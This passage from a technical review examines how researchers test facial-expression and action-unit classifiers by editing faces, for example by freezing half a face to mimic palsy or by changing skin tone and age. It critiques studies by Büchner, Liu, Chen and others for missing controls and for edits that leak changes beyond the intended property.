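Accuracy is 80 per cent before and after the edit. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired answers, shows no difference because it compares the 60 faces that went from right to wrong with the 60 that went from wrong to right. But those 120 changed labels put the flip rate at 12 per cent or more. It could be as high as 26 per cent if all 140 faces that were wrong both times also changed from one wrong label to another. If a sham edit flips 4 per cent of the labels and the real edit flips 12 per cent, then about 8 percentage points of the flip rate are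 due to the property.

*Exact on Paper* (2026) found almost the same pattern in a real experiment on language models. It tested ways of running the models with fewer computing resources. One method, storing some of the model's intermediate results in a less precise number format, turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so accuracy barely changed. It flipped 3.4 per cent of graded answers. Running the same requests in a different order, which works like a sham edit, flipped about half as many. Without that comparison, the number format would have seemed to cause about twice as many flips as it did.

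A model can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reordered the options in multiple-choice questions for language models, points out that a question never flips if the model always gives the same wrong answer. It also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. For faces, this suggests that the same classifier would have a lower flip rate on a test set full of obvious grins than on one full of faint expressions. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when they are measured on the same faces.

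Testers can also record how far the probabilities move, which reveals changes too small to flip a label, but this measure can mislead too. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, gradually darkened the fur of an animal in a photograph and tested three classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. Two were trained on pictures in which fur colour indicated the species, and their predictions flipped as the fur darkened. The third was trained on ordinary pictures and classified the animal correctly throughout. Yet the average change in output per step was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the two biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so this measure alone would hardly have distinguished them. Darkening the background changed the outputs by less than 0.001 per step and flipped no labels, but the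 effect was statistically significant for all three.

### Raising one action unit at a time

An action-unit detector has many outputs, so a test that raises action unit $a$ should record what happens to all of them. If $q_b(x_i)$ is the detector's probability for action unit $b$ on face $i$, and $x_i^{a}$ is the same face with $a$ raised, the average response is

$$M_{ab}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[q_b(x_i^{a})-q_b(x_i)\right]$$

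For an ideal detector, $M_{a,b}$ is large where $a=b$ and near zero everywhere else. For example, raising the lip corners (AU12) should produce a large $M_{12,12}$ but leave $M_{12,6}$, the response of the output for raised cheeks (AU6), near zero.

Real detectors could fail this test by relying on a shortcut. In *Facial movement synergies and Action Unit detection from distal wearable Electromyography* (2020), human coders found that AU6 and AU12 almost always occurred together in smiles, so a detector could report AU6 whenever the lip corners go up, without using the eye region, and rarely be wrong. This may even raise its benchmark scores, because Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya (2020) found in *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection* that the combinations in which action units occur strongly affect F1 and similar scores. The shortcut would fail on someone who smiles politely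 without raising the cheeks. A strong pull on the lip corners also pushes the cheeks up a little, so the tester should use a moderate one or have a trained coder check the images for AU6.

In *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on expression classifiers. They trained 40 networks on KDEF, a Swedish set of posed photographs, and 40 on a similar Japanese set called KRC. The Swedish-trained networks classified expressions correctly on 76 per cent of Swedish faces and 41 per cent of Japanese ones. The Japanese-trained networks were correct on 75 per cent of Japanese faces and 50 per cent of Swedish ones.

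To find out what the networks had learned, Inagaki and colleagues used face-modelling software to raise each of 20 action units on a resting face, one at a time and in 11 steps. They subtracted each network's output for the resting face to isolate the effect of each movement. In both groups of networks, raising AU12 increased the "happy" output and raising AU4 (brows lowered) increased the "angry" output. But AU22, which pushes the lips forward into a funnel, increased "angry" in the Swedish-trained networks and reduced it in the Japanese-trained ones. Across all 20 action units, the two groups' responses correlated at 0.71 for "happy" but only 0.12 for "angry".

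These responses help explain the errors networks made when tested on the unfamiliar dataset. If one group of networks linked an action unit to "sad" and the other linked it to "angry", the networks tended to confuse sad and angry faces. The correlation between response similarity and confusion was 0.59 in one direction and 0.49 in the other. Inagaki and colleagues attribute the difference in responses to culture. That is possible, but the two sets of posers may also have received different instructions, and the test only shows what the networks learned from each dataset. It also used a single face with an average Swedish skin texture, so it cannot show whether the responses vary from person to person.

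### Happy faces of patients with facial palsy

*Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed intervention study of expression classifiers so far, and it concerns facial symmetry. The researchers first looked for an association by comparing 36 healthy people with 36 patients who had long-standing palsy on one side of the face. Everyone imitated a happy expression several times, which produced 288 images of healthy people and 503 of patients. The researchers then ran 17 classifiers trained on AffectNet, FER2013 or RAF-DB on these images. The six trained on FER2013 recognised, on average, 97.40 per cent of the healthy people's happy faces and 58.25 per cent of the patients'.

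They then tested whether each classifier's "happy" output depended on symmetry. They used two measures of symmetry: whether the person had palsy, and how similar the two halves of the face were according to a neural network. For each measure they ran three statistical tests and took the majority result. They found a dependence in 33 of the 34 combinations of classifier and measure.

This does not yet show that asymmetry causes the errors. Büchner and colleagues recorded the healthy people with a RealSense depth camera and the patients with a 3dMD system, so the difference in cameras could explain some of the errors. The patient group also included more women (28, compared with 19 in the healthy group). As with the Parkinson's patients described earlier, the test counts "neutral" as an error even if a patient's attempted smile barely shows.

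Results from the three classifiers trained on RAF-DB suggest that the recordings strongly affected recognition. POSTER V2 recognised 9 per cent of the healthy people's happy faces and 38 per cent of the patients', and DAN recognised 32 and 54 per cent. Palsy is unlikely to make a smile easier to recognise, so these networks probably did better on the patients' images for some other reason. Two versions of another classifier, HSEmotion, recognised no happy faces in either group, which looks more like a problem with how the images were prepared than a failure to recognise smiles.

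Palsy can also cause errors before classification, when a model locates facial landmarks. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (2019) found that a standard landmark model had an average error of 7.1 on healthy people and 8.6 on patients. Retraining the model on faces that included patients reduced its error on patients to 6.0. More accurate landmarks alone might therefore raise a classifier's accuracy on patients.

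### Freezing half of a face

To study intervention rather than association, Büchner and colleagues drew a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Labelled training images determine the network's weights, and the weights and a new image together determine the network's output. The test concerns the arrow from facial symmetry to that output. In ordinary photographs, symmetry has causes, such as illness, that also affect the image in other ways. The notation do(symmetry = $s$) means that the tester sets symmetry to $s$ regardless of those causes.

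They did this with FLAME, a three-dimensional face model that describes a face as a mesh of points. One set of numbers determines who the person is, and another set of 50, written $\varphi$, determines the expression by moving the points away from their resting positions. If $E$ translates these 50 numbers into movements, the points on each side move by

$$\Delta_{\text{right}}=t\,E\varphi,\qquad \Delta_{\text{left}}=s\,t\,E\varphi$$

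The strength $t$ runs from 0, a face at rest, to 1, the full expression. The symmetry $s$ runs from 0, where the left side does not move, to 1, where it moves fully. At $s=0.5$ and $t=1$, for example, the right side shows a full smile and the left side half of one. The person, skin, lighting and camera position stay the same.

The researchers created 200 artificial people. For each person, classifier and emotion, an optimisation program searched for the expression numbers that gave the classifier's highest output for that emotion, with the expression at full strength and full symmetry. They then rendered the face at 10 levels of symmetry, each with 90 time steps that imitate an expression appearing over three seconds. With 17 classifiers and six emotions, this adds up to about 18 million images.

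For each person, the outputs form a surface $F(s,t)$ over symmetry and time. An unaffected classifier would have a surface that is flat along the symmetry direction, so Büchner and colleagues calculated the slope in that direction at every point of the grid and averaged it:

$$\mathcal S=\frac{1}{10\cdot 90}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\frac{\partial F(s,t)}{\partial s}$$

They then averaged over the 200 people. A positive score means the output rises with symmetry. All 102 scores, one for each combination of classifier and emotion, were positive. The largest was 0.0373, for surprise in POSTER V2 trained on RAF-DB. Each step towards symmetry raised that output by 3.7 percentage points on average. A frozen left side is nine steps from full symmetry, so the total difference is about a third of the output's full range.

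Adding up slopes from one end of a path to the other gives the difference in height between the ends:

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(s,t)}{\partial s}\,ds=F(1,t)-F(0,t)$$

The score is therefore close to a comparison between symmetrical faces and faces with one frozen side, and it depends little on the levels in between. A classifier whose output rose and then fell by the same amount would score zero. Penzel and Denzler avoided this in their later paper by using the absolute size of each slope, but random ups and downs then add to the score instead of cancelling out.

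Accuracy on the rendered faces fell too. At full strength, the 17 classifiers recognised 90 per cent of the happy faces on average when both sides moved in full, 57 per cent when the left side moved half as far and 26 per cent when it did not move. (The averages in the paper, 64 and 41 per cent for the last two, leave out classifiers that got every face wrong.) The table gives the accuracy on happy faces for nine of them, in per cent:

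| Classifier | Trained on | Symmetry score | Rendered, $s=1$ | Rendered, $s=0.5$ | Rendered, $s=0$ | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER V2 | AffectNet, 7 categories | 0.0234 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 98 | 61 |
| POSTER V2 | AffectNet, 8 categories | 0.0214 | 99 | 21 | 0 | 90 | 37 |
| POSTER V2 | RAF-DB | 0.0313 | 100 | 80 | 26 | 9 | 38 |
| DAN | AffectNet, 7 categories | 0.0242 | 100 | 99 | 58 | 94 | 63 |
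| DAN | AffectNet, 8 categories | 0.0112 | 89 | 31 | 0 | 91 | 46 |
| DAN | RAF-DB | 0.0205 | 95 | 66 | 30 | 32 | 54 |
| DDAMFN++ | RAF-DB | 0.0134 | 100 | 99 | 69 | 91 | 76 |
| Residual Masking Network | FER2013 | 0.0251 | 100 | 89 | 34 | 92 | 59 |
| Segmentation-VGG19 | FER2013 | 0.0238 | 99 | 40 | 2 | 97 | 32 |

The two AffectNet versions of POSTER V2 have almost the same symmetry score, but with the left side of the face frozen, the seven-category version still recognises 87 per cent of the happy faces, while the eight-category version, which adds contempt, recognises none. The same happens with DAN, and with HSEmotion, which falls from 96 per cent with seven categories to zero with eight. The eight-category models are probably labelling these faces as contempt, since a smile on one side of the mouth resembles the textbook description of it. If so, much of this apparent failure is a defensible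 reading of a face without palsy, but it would be a serious mistake for a patient with palsy who is trying to smile.

### How strong the evidence for symmetry is

Büchner and colleagues conclude that they have verified a causal link between facial symmetry and the classifiers' behaviour. Changing the faces did change the outputs, but freezing the left side also removes half of the face's movement. A weak, perfectly symmetrical smile would probably lower the output for happiness too, so the experiment does not show whether the classifiers responded to the asymmetry or to the weaker expression.

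How the researchers chose the faces also favours a positive score. Each face started with the expression that the classifier being tested rated highest, so most changes would lower the output, whether or not they affected symmetry. The output could still have risen, because the program searched only expressions in which both sides moved fully, and a half-frozen face could have been rated higher. But 102 positive scores out of 102 are less surprising than they would be for faces chosen another way.

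The starting outputs also explain most of the differences between the scores. Some optimised faces reached an output close to 1, while others, especially frightened ones, stayed far lower. Across the 102 combinations, the starting output and the symmetry score correlate at about 0.95. An output that starts at 0.1 cannot fall by 0.3, so a low score may only mean that the classifier never recognised the expression well. Büchner and colleagues suggest this explanation for fear and for DDAMFN++, a classifier with low scores on most expressions. The scores are therefore a poor way to rank classifiers by how much they depend on symmetry, especially because each classifier was tested on different faces.

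Statistical significance adds little here because, in every combination Büchner and colleagues report, the result was significant for at least 129 of the 200 people, and usually for all of them. To test whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffled the outputs among the ten levels of symmetry 10,000 times, keeping each output at its own time step, and counted how often the shuffled score was larger than the real one. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests; with 200 people, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

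If each shuffle had moved all 90 time steps together, about one in 45 would have put the highest and lowest outputs at the two ends by chance, far too often to meet that threshold. The shuffles must therefore have moved each time step separately. This treats the 90 time steps as independent evidence, although neighbouring ones show almost the same picture, so even a tiny effect becomes significant. For DDAMFN++ trained on RAF-DB, the score for fear was 0.0002, equivalent to a change of about 0.2 percentage points from a frozen side to full symmetry, yet it was significant for all 200 people.

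The results on rendered faces also do little to predict accuracy on patients. POSTER V2 trained on RAF-DB has the highest symmetry score for happiness of all 17 classifiers, but it did 29 points better on patients than on healthy people. Among the 11 classifiers that recognised at least 89 per cent of the healthy people's happy faces, the correlation between the symmetry score and the loss of accuracy on patients is only about 0.24, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that these patients had synkinesis, in which muscles contract together involuntarily, so that an eye might close during a smile. A frozen half-face does not imitate this, as Büchner and colleagues acknowledge.

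Botulinum toxin can make a real face more symmetrical without strengthening its expression. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) injected it into overactive facial muscles of 11 patients and filmed them before the injections and three weeks later. The patients' smiles, raised brows and lower lips became significantly more symmetrical, but the commercial software FaceReader gave no significantly higher scores for happiness or any other emotion. Müller and colleagues suggest that the toxin also made the faces less active, and that the two effects cancelled out. This fits the idea that the strength of an expression affects the software's scores. With only 11 patients and no control group, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

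Surgery that restores movement has a clearer effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* (Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 patients in which FaceReader's "happy" signal during posed smiles rose from 13 per cent before surgery to 42 per cent afterwards, compared with 53 per cent in healthy people. A transplanted muscle makes the smile both stronger and more symmetrical, so this study can't separate the effects of strength and symmetry either.

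### A control with the same amount of movement

The missing control is a symmetrical face with a weaker expression. When the right side moves with strength $t$ and the left side with strength $st$, the average strength is $t(1+s)/2$. The comparison face should therefore have both sides moving with that strength. This splits the loss of output into two parts:

$$F(1,t)-F(s,t)=\underbrace{F(1,t)-F\!\left(1,\tfrac{t(1+s)}{2}\right)}_{\text{weaker expression}}+\underbrace{F\!\left(1,\tfrac{t(1+s)}{2}\right)-F(s,t)}_{\text{asymmetry}}$$

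Suppose a classifier's output for happiness is 0.90 for a full smile and 0.50 when the left side of the face is frozen. If a symmetrical smile at half strength gets 0.55, the weaker expression accounts for 0.35 of the 0.40 drop and asymmetry for the other 0.05. If the half-strength smile gets 0.85 instead, the weaker expression accounts for 0.05 and asymmetry for 0.35.

Büchner and colleagues could calculate both parts from outputs they already have. Each expression in their grid develops from rest, so the grid contains fully symmetrical faces at 90 strengths.

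The result may depend on the definition of "the same amount of movement". Freezing the left side halves the average distance that points on the face move, so the matching symmetrical face has a strength of 0.5. With a root-mean-square average, which gives large movements more weight, the matching strength is 0.71. A classifier's output could rise steeply between these two strengths, so reporting both comparisons would be safest. If the half-frozen face scores lower than both symmetrical faces, reduced movement is unlikely to explain the difference.

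Removing the advantage of the optimised faces would require new images. The researchers could copy expressions from recordings of real people and show the same faces to all 17 classifiers. They could also reverse the search by freezing the left side of the face, finding the expression that gives the highest output, and then letting the left side move. If the output still rose as the face became symmetrical, the starting point could not explain the increase.

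## Tests with edited photographs, and whether the edits change only what they should

A classifier trained on photographs may react to a rendered face partly because the face does not look like a photograph. Editing a real picture avoids this problem. A tester could edit the snapshot of the woman laughing at her kitchen table so that she looks seventy, has darker skin or no longer raises her cheeks. Everything else should stay the same, as it does with a rendered face, but a generative image model does not guarantee this. It has learned from photographs which features tend to occur together, so making the woman older may also weaken her smile.

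### How a photograph becomes a pair

One family of editors uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a picture of a face. A second network finds the code that best reproduces a given photograph. To make faces look younger, researchers train a linear classifier to separate the codes of many photographs labelled "young" from those labelled "not young". They then move a photograph's code along the direction $d$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The face in $G(z+\lambda d)$ looks younger as $\lambda$ increases and older as it decreases.

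Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used such edits to test a classifier that detects smiles. If $f$ is the classifier's output, its score sensitivity to a direction is

$$S(d)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\right]$$

Both pictures come from the generator, so a flaw in how it draws faces affects both. The test loses some realism because Denton and colleagues sampled the codes at random, so most of the faces are not those of real people. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* cites one of their results, that editing faces along the "young" direction changed the label of 7 per cent of the images from smiling to not smiling.

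Either the classifier relied on signs of age, or the edit weakened the smiles. The edit could do this if, for example, 60 per cent of the younger celebrities in the labelled photographs smile but only 40 per cent of the older ones do, because the direction that separates the two groups would then include some smiling. Denton and colleagues therefore balanced the groups so that smiles were equally common in both. But the labels only record whether a person is smiling, so the groups could still differ in how broad their smiles are.

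They also chose not to edit gender. The direction for "male" would have changed a set of correlated features, and they recommend editing observable ones, such as a beard, instead. Their reasons are mainly ethical, but there is also a practical one. If a classifier's output changes when a face is made to look more masculine, the tester cannot tell whether the jaw, the brows or the missing make-up caused the change.

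Newer editors are diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps and can follow a written instruction such as "make this woman look seventy". The tester no longer needs labelled photographs or a latent direction, but they have less control over what else the editor changes.

### Edits of increasing strength

Penzel and Denzler, whose cat and dog experiment came up earlier, use a setting of these editors called the guidance scale. At every step, the editor predicts the noise once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, and then multiplies the difference by $s$:

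$$\bar e=e(\varnothing)+s\left[e(c)-e(\varnothing)\right]$$

A larger $s$ makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Raising $s$ in equal steps produces a series of pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$, in which an animal's fur gradually darkens, for example. The expected property gradient magnitude is the average size of the slope of the classifier's output $F$ along this series:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\nabla F(x_i)\right|$$

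A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. A series of edits can reveal effects that a single pair would miss. For example, if a young man's brown hair turns grey and then white, an age classifier might first label him as old and then as young again, because some young people bleach their hair.

In the fur experiment, the scale went from 1.05 to 14.7 in 91 steps of 0.15. Over those steps, a biased classifier's score of 0.0109 corresponds to a total movement in its output of about 0.99, nearly the full range. The ordinary classifier's score of 0.0099 corresponds to about 0.90, but its output never crossed 0.5, so it must have moved back and forth, which is why the two scores were so close. The score also depends on the number of steps, since halving their size would roughly halve it.

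The guidance scale also does not measure the property itself. With the same settings, fur darkened early in some photographs and late in others. When Penzel and Denzler tried to use the editor to change the background but not the fur, it changed mostly the animal in one case and replaced the animal in another, so they adjusted the backgrounds with ordinary image processing instead. In a test of classifiers that sort faces into young and old, they edited hair colour in a portrait, and high settings introduced unintended changes. None of their experiments involves expressions, but a tester could use the same method to age a resting face in steps and record an expression classifier's output for sadness.

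### Edits of skin tone, age and gender presentation

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, edited 100 greyscale photographs of Black and white people in pain. For each one they made a version with a different skin tone, a version with a different age and a version with both changed. Crowd workers then graded six action units in each of the 400 pictures, and the researchers combined the grades into the Prkachin and Solomon pain score, which runs from 0 to 16:

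$$\text{PSPI}=\text{AU4}+\max(\text{AU6},\text{AU7})+\max(\text{AU9},\text{AU10})+\text{AU43}$$

AU9 wrinkles the nose and AU43 closes the eyes. On an American platform, light-skinned faces averaged 11.9 and dark-skinned faces averaged 10.8. On a Chinese platform, the averages were 10.6 and 9.6. Older-looking faces scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than younger-looking ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to bias in the raters. They checked that face-recognition software still identified both faces in each pair as the same person, that a detector of faked images did not flag the edits, and that facial landmarks had not moved. But the landmark software they used, BlazeFace, locates only six points (the eyes, the ears, the tip of the nose and the middle of the mouth), and lowered brows or a wrinkled nose would hardly move any of them. The largest difference between light and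 dark skin was in AU9, which people recognise mostly by its wrinkles, and an edit could easily have softened those. Even a perfect edit might make the wrinkles harder to see, because shadows stand out less on dark skin in a greyscale picture. The raters may well have been biased, but these checks cannot rule out softened wrinkles or weaker shadows as the cause.

Liu and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 network on the ratings. Its predictions for a face and for the same face with a different skin tone differed by only 1.3 per cent. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the network was inaccurate, with predictions typically 3.6 points off those of a pain doctor. When the researchers added race, gender and age as inputs, the error fell to 2.8 points, but the difference between skin tones rose to 13.4 per cent.

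*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for such edits. The researchers chose eight photographs for each of six occupations and used a commercial editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, to turn each into ten versions that differ in race and gender presentation. They changed only the name of the group in each instruction, and always asked the editor to keep the person's expression, approximate age, pose, clothes, lighting and background. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.

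They used the 480 pictures to ask five vision-language models who looked richer, better educated or safer to approach, and what salary to offer. The models tended to pick the male versions for income and the female versions for safety. Chen and colleagues did not ask about expressions, so their study supplies a method and no evidence about expression recognition. The same is true of some of the other work with edits:

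| Study | What the researchers edited | What they tested | Evidence on expression recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton and colleagues | apparent age and other facial attributes | a smile classifier | yes, for smiles |
| Liu and colleagues | skin tone, apparent age | people grading action units; one pain network | mostly about people |
| Penzel and Denzler | fur, backgrounds, hair, skin patches, object angle | classifiers for animals, age, skin lesions and objects | none |
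| Chen and colleagues | race and gender presentation | judgements of income, education, safety and salary | none |

### When the expression changes too

An edit leaks if it changes something besides the intended property. Chen and colleagues checked whether edits had changed the expression by having a vision-language model label every edited face as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1 per cent of the pictures, the label differed from the most common one among the edited versions of the same photograph. The true share may be higher, because the three labels do not distinguish a broad smile from a faint one. The labels were also not compared with the original's, so the check would miss a change that the editor made to all ten versions.

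For their purpose the leak mattered little. After they removed the affected pictures, the models' preferences about safety ranked the groups in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.94. In a test of an expression classifier, the same leak could account for almost the whole result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs in which the expression really changed, $r$ the flip rate on the clean pairs and $c$ the flip rate on the leaked ones. The tester measures

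$$R=(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,c$$

Suppose a good classifier flips on only 2 per cent of the pairs in which the edit preserved the expression, and detects 80 per cent of the changes in the other pairs. If the edit changed the expression in 12 per cent of pairs ($\varepsilon=0.12$), the measured flip rate is 11 per cent. Most of these flips are correct, and a classifier that detected fewer of the changed expressions would have a lower flip rate and so appear more robust.

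A classifier can also appear to treat groups unequally because the edits alter expression more often in one group than in another. If the expression changes in 5 per cent of the pairs made from young faces and 20 per cent of those made from old ones, the same classifier's output will appear to change for 6 per cent of the young faces and 18 per cent of the old. Unintended changes can hide a bias as well. If an ageing edit happens to broaden the smile, a classifier that tends to label old faces as sad may give the same output before and after the edit, because the broader smile offsets the bias.

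There is good evidence that edits often change more than they should, and more often for some groups of people than others, though most of it concerns properties other than expression. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three freely available editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but 62 to 71 per cent of the 5,040 edited portraits had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for white people.

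Two vision-language models made these judgements, and human raters saw a weaker effect. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the models gave the three editors average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 portraits. Human raters gave the same portraits averages of 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far from 3. The raters agreed with the models that the effect differed between racial groups. The editing instructions called for large changes to clothes and surroundings, so a small edit to one part of the face might lighten the skin less often.

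Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, generated about a million images with six editing models. They applied four instructions in a row to photographs of celebrities, changing hair, hats, glasses or head pose, and used face-recognition software to measure how closely the result resembled the person. For most models, the similarity score fell by 22 to 33 per cent on average over the sequence. Some of this drop would be expected even from a perfect edit, because a hat or a turned head makes a person harder to recognise in real photographs too.

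Nair and colleagues also counted unrequested changes, such as a new hair colour after an instruction about hairstyle. The editors averaged between 14 and 28 of these per 100 instructions, apart from one that did much worse. A vision-language model did the counting, and it agreed with human annotators on only about 80 per cent of the features, so some of these changes may be counting errors. Unrequested changes were more common on men, especially those with dark skin, and on old faces, and this unevenness can make a classifier look unfair. They left out edits of expression because they considered them too subtle to evaluate, so the largest study of facial editing does not show whether those edits change anything else, which is what people testing expression recognition most need to know.

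### Editing a single action unit

Editing one action unit tends to change others, because action units occur together in the photographs used to train editing models. An editing direction for AU1, which raises the inner brows, will usually raise the outer brows (AU2) as well. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that naming an emotion in the prompt also shifts the apparent age and race of generated faces.

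Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, try to separate action units in the code of a diffusion-based editor. They take the other action units into account when they estimate each direction, so that the direction for AU1 does not also absorb AU2. For features without suitable labels, such as glasses, they remove the shared part geometrically. If $n$ is a direction of length 1 that adds glasses, the corrected direction is

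$$d'=d-(d\cdot n)\,n$$

Moving along $d'$ no longer moves the code along $n$. This can weaken the intended edit if the two features really overlap. Kirchner and colleagues also neutralise any existing expression before editing, because adding AU12 to a face that is already smiling would produce a smile of unknown strength. Some faces still had a slightly open mouth after neutralisation.

To check for leaks, they measured the correlations between action units. The average absolute correlation was 0.16 in real photographs and 0.09 in the generated ones. They conclude that their method reduces unwanted combinations, and it probably does, but the number is hard to interpret. Each edited face was supposed to show exactly one of twelve action units, with the other eleven absent, so even perfect edits would produce a correlation of $-1/11$, or about −0.09, between any two action units. A leak raises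 the correlation between the two action units involved, perhaps from −0.09 to +0.09, which would leave the average absolute correlation unchanged. A matrix like $M_{ab}$ in the previous section would show the leaks directly.

### Checking the pairs

The most direct check is to have trained FACS coders grade the action units in both versions of each face. They should see the pictures one at a time, in random order, without knowing which are edited. The tester can then compare the grades within each pair and repeat the analysis on only the pairs whose grades match.

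Coders are not perfectly neutral either. If Liu and colleagues are right about their raters, people grade the same movement differently when only the skin tone changes, and a tester would mistake this for a leak. Their raters were crowd workers who had passed a short test, so certified coders may do better. Testers could check this by showing coders two rendered faces with identical movements and different skin. If the grades differ, the difference comes from the coders or from how visible the movement is.

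An action-unit detector can check thousands of pairs quickly, but it may share the faults of the model being tested. If both mistake the deep lines of an older face for a raised upper lip, the detector will register the ageing edit as a change of expression, the tester will discard the pair, and the model's error will disappear from the results. Using a detector trained on other data reduces this risk. Kirchner and colleagues measured their correlations with FaceReader, which is made by the company that employs three of the four authors. They point out that FaceReader's correlations on real photographs closely match those of human coders. But a detector that inferred AU6 from AU12, the shortcut described earlier, would also match them and would fail only on the unusual combinations that the edits produce.

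*Tensor-based Emotion Editing in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2022) tested 5,000 edited faces with an expression classifier trained on FER2013. Edits meant to add fear mostly raised the classifier's output for surprise, and edits meant to add disgust also raised its output for anger. The paper blames the classifier, because it confused the same emotions on the original photographs used to learn the edits. That may be right, but it would mean the test didn't show whether the edits worked.

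A sham edit, such as changing the colour of the woman's jacket, is still useful. But it cannot reveal a smile that fades only when the editor makes her older, so it does not replace the coders.

### Removing an action unit from an explanation

Some newer systems output an explanation with each answer, for example that a face is happy because the cheeks are raised and the lip corners pulled. Such an explanation is faithful if the action units it names are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by removing a named action unit and checking whether the predicted emotion changes.

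Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, remove action units inside the network instead of editing the photograph. Their network first turns the face into one number between 0 and 1 for each action unit, then predicts pain or an emotion from these numbers alone. They remove an action unit by setting its number to zero. Using a list of the action units that should matter for each answer, they calculate two scores. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which removing a listed action unit moves the output in the expected direction. Invariance is the share in which removing an unlisted one leaves the output almost unchanged.

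For pain, the list consists of the six action units in the PSPI formula. Huynh and colleagues trained one network in the normal way and another with an added penalty for low sensitivity and invariance. They tested both on UNBC, always on people left out of training:

| | Normal training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the action units used and the six on the list | 0.08 | 0.57 |
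| Sensitivity | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Invariance | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| AUC for detecting pain | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The normally trained network detected pain slightly better while relying mostly on the wrong action units, which would not have been clear from accuracy alone. The improvement from the penalty is less surprising, because the penalty rewards what the scores measure. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the list it is given and does not discover it. When they trained an emotion network on a scrambled list, it followed the scrambled list more closely than the correct one.

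The sensitivity score also has a flaw for pain. PSPI counts only the larger of AU6 and AU7. If AU6 has grade 2 and AU7 has grade 3, removing AU6 leaves the pain score unchanged, so a network that calculated PSPI perfectly would fail the test on that frame. The test can also be too lenient, because any change counts as a success, however small.

An explanation can be faithful to the list used in training and still be wrong about the face. On videos from Aff-Wild2, only 24 per cent of the action units a network relied on were visible in the frame when it was trained with a list derived from automatic labels, compared with 59 per cent when the list was based on EMFACS.

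Huynh and colleagues then added a small language model that writes the explanation. When its wording was unconstrained, removing an action unit from the network's numbers removed it from the text in only 6 per cent of cases, apparently because the text followed the usual pattern for each emotion. The figure rose to 62 per cent when the researchers discouraged the language model from naming any action unit with a low number. Part of the remaining gap arises because some action units were never named in the text, so they could not disappear from it. An ordinary language model with no special training, given the action units as a written list, changed its predicted emotion as expected in 57 per cent of cases, so this kind of consistency is not hard to achieve.

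Because the intervention happens inside the network, it cannot show whether the number for AU12 depends on the lip corners. The network could pass even if that number responded to the cheeks instead. Testing the whole path from face to explanation would require editing the photograph, which Huynh and colleagues leave to future work. A tester could lower the woman's lip corners and check whether the explanation still includes AU12 and the answer is still "happy". The tester could then compare this with the effect of removing an action unit that the explanation did not name. Lowering the lip corners would have to leave her cheeks raised, because if AU6 faded as well, the tester could not tell which of the two had changed the answer.

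## Methods meant to reduce the losses, and what they gain

Developers can try to reduce performance losses between datasets by changing the face images before a model processes them, changing how the model learns, or adjusting the model once it is in use. Methods for action units mostly change the images or the training, and several of the best known date from before 2025. The most informative recent study tested methods that adjust expression classifiers in use. One method raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on one pair of datasets and lowered it by 14 on another.

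### Giving every face the same appearance

A detector can mistake heavy brows for lowered ones. To reduce such errors, *DeepFN* (Hernandez, McDuff and colleagues, 2021) used face-swapping software to transfer everyone's expressions onto the same face. The researchers chose the most expressive person in BP4D as the template. For every other person, they trained an encoder that compresses a greyscale picture into a code, and two decoders that turn the code back into a picture, one for the template and one for the other person. Because both people share the encoder, the code mainly captures what varies in both, such as head pose and expression. Passing the other person's code through the template's decoder therefore produces a picture of the template making that person's expression. A small network then detects action units in the swapped pictures.

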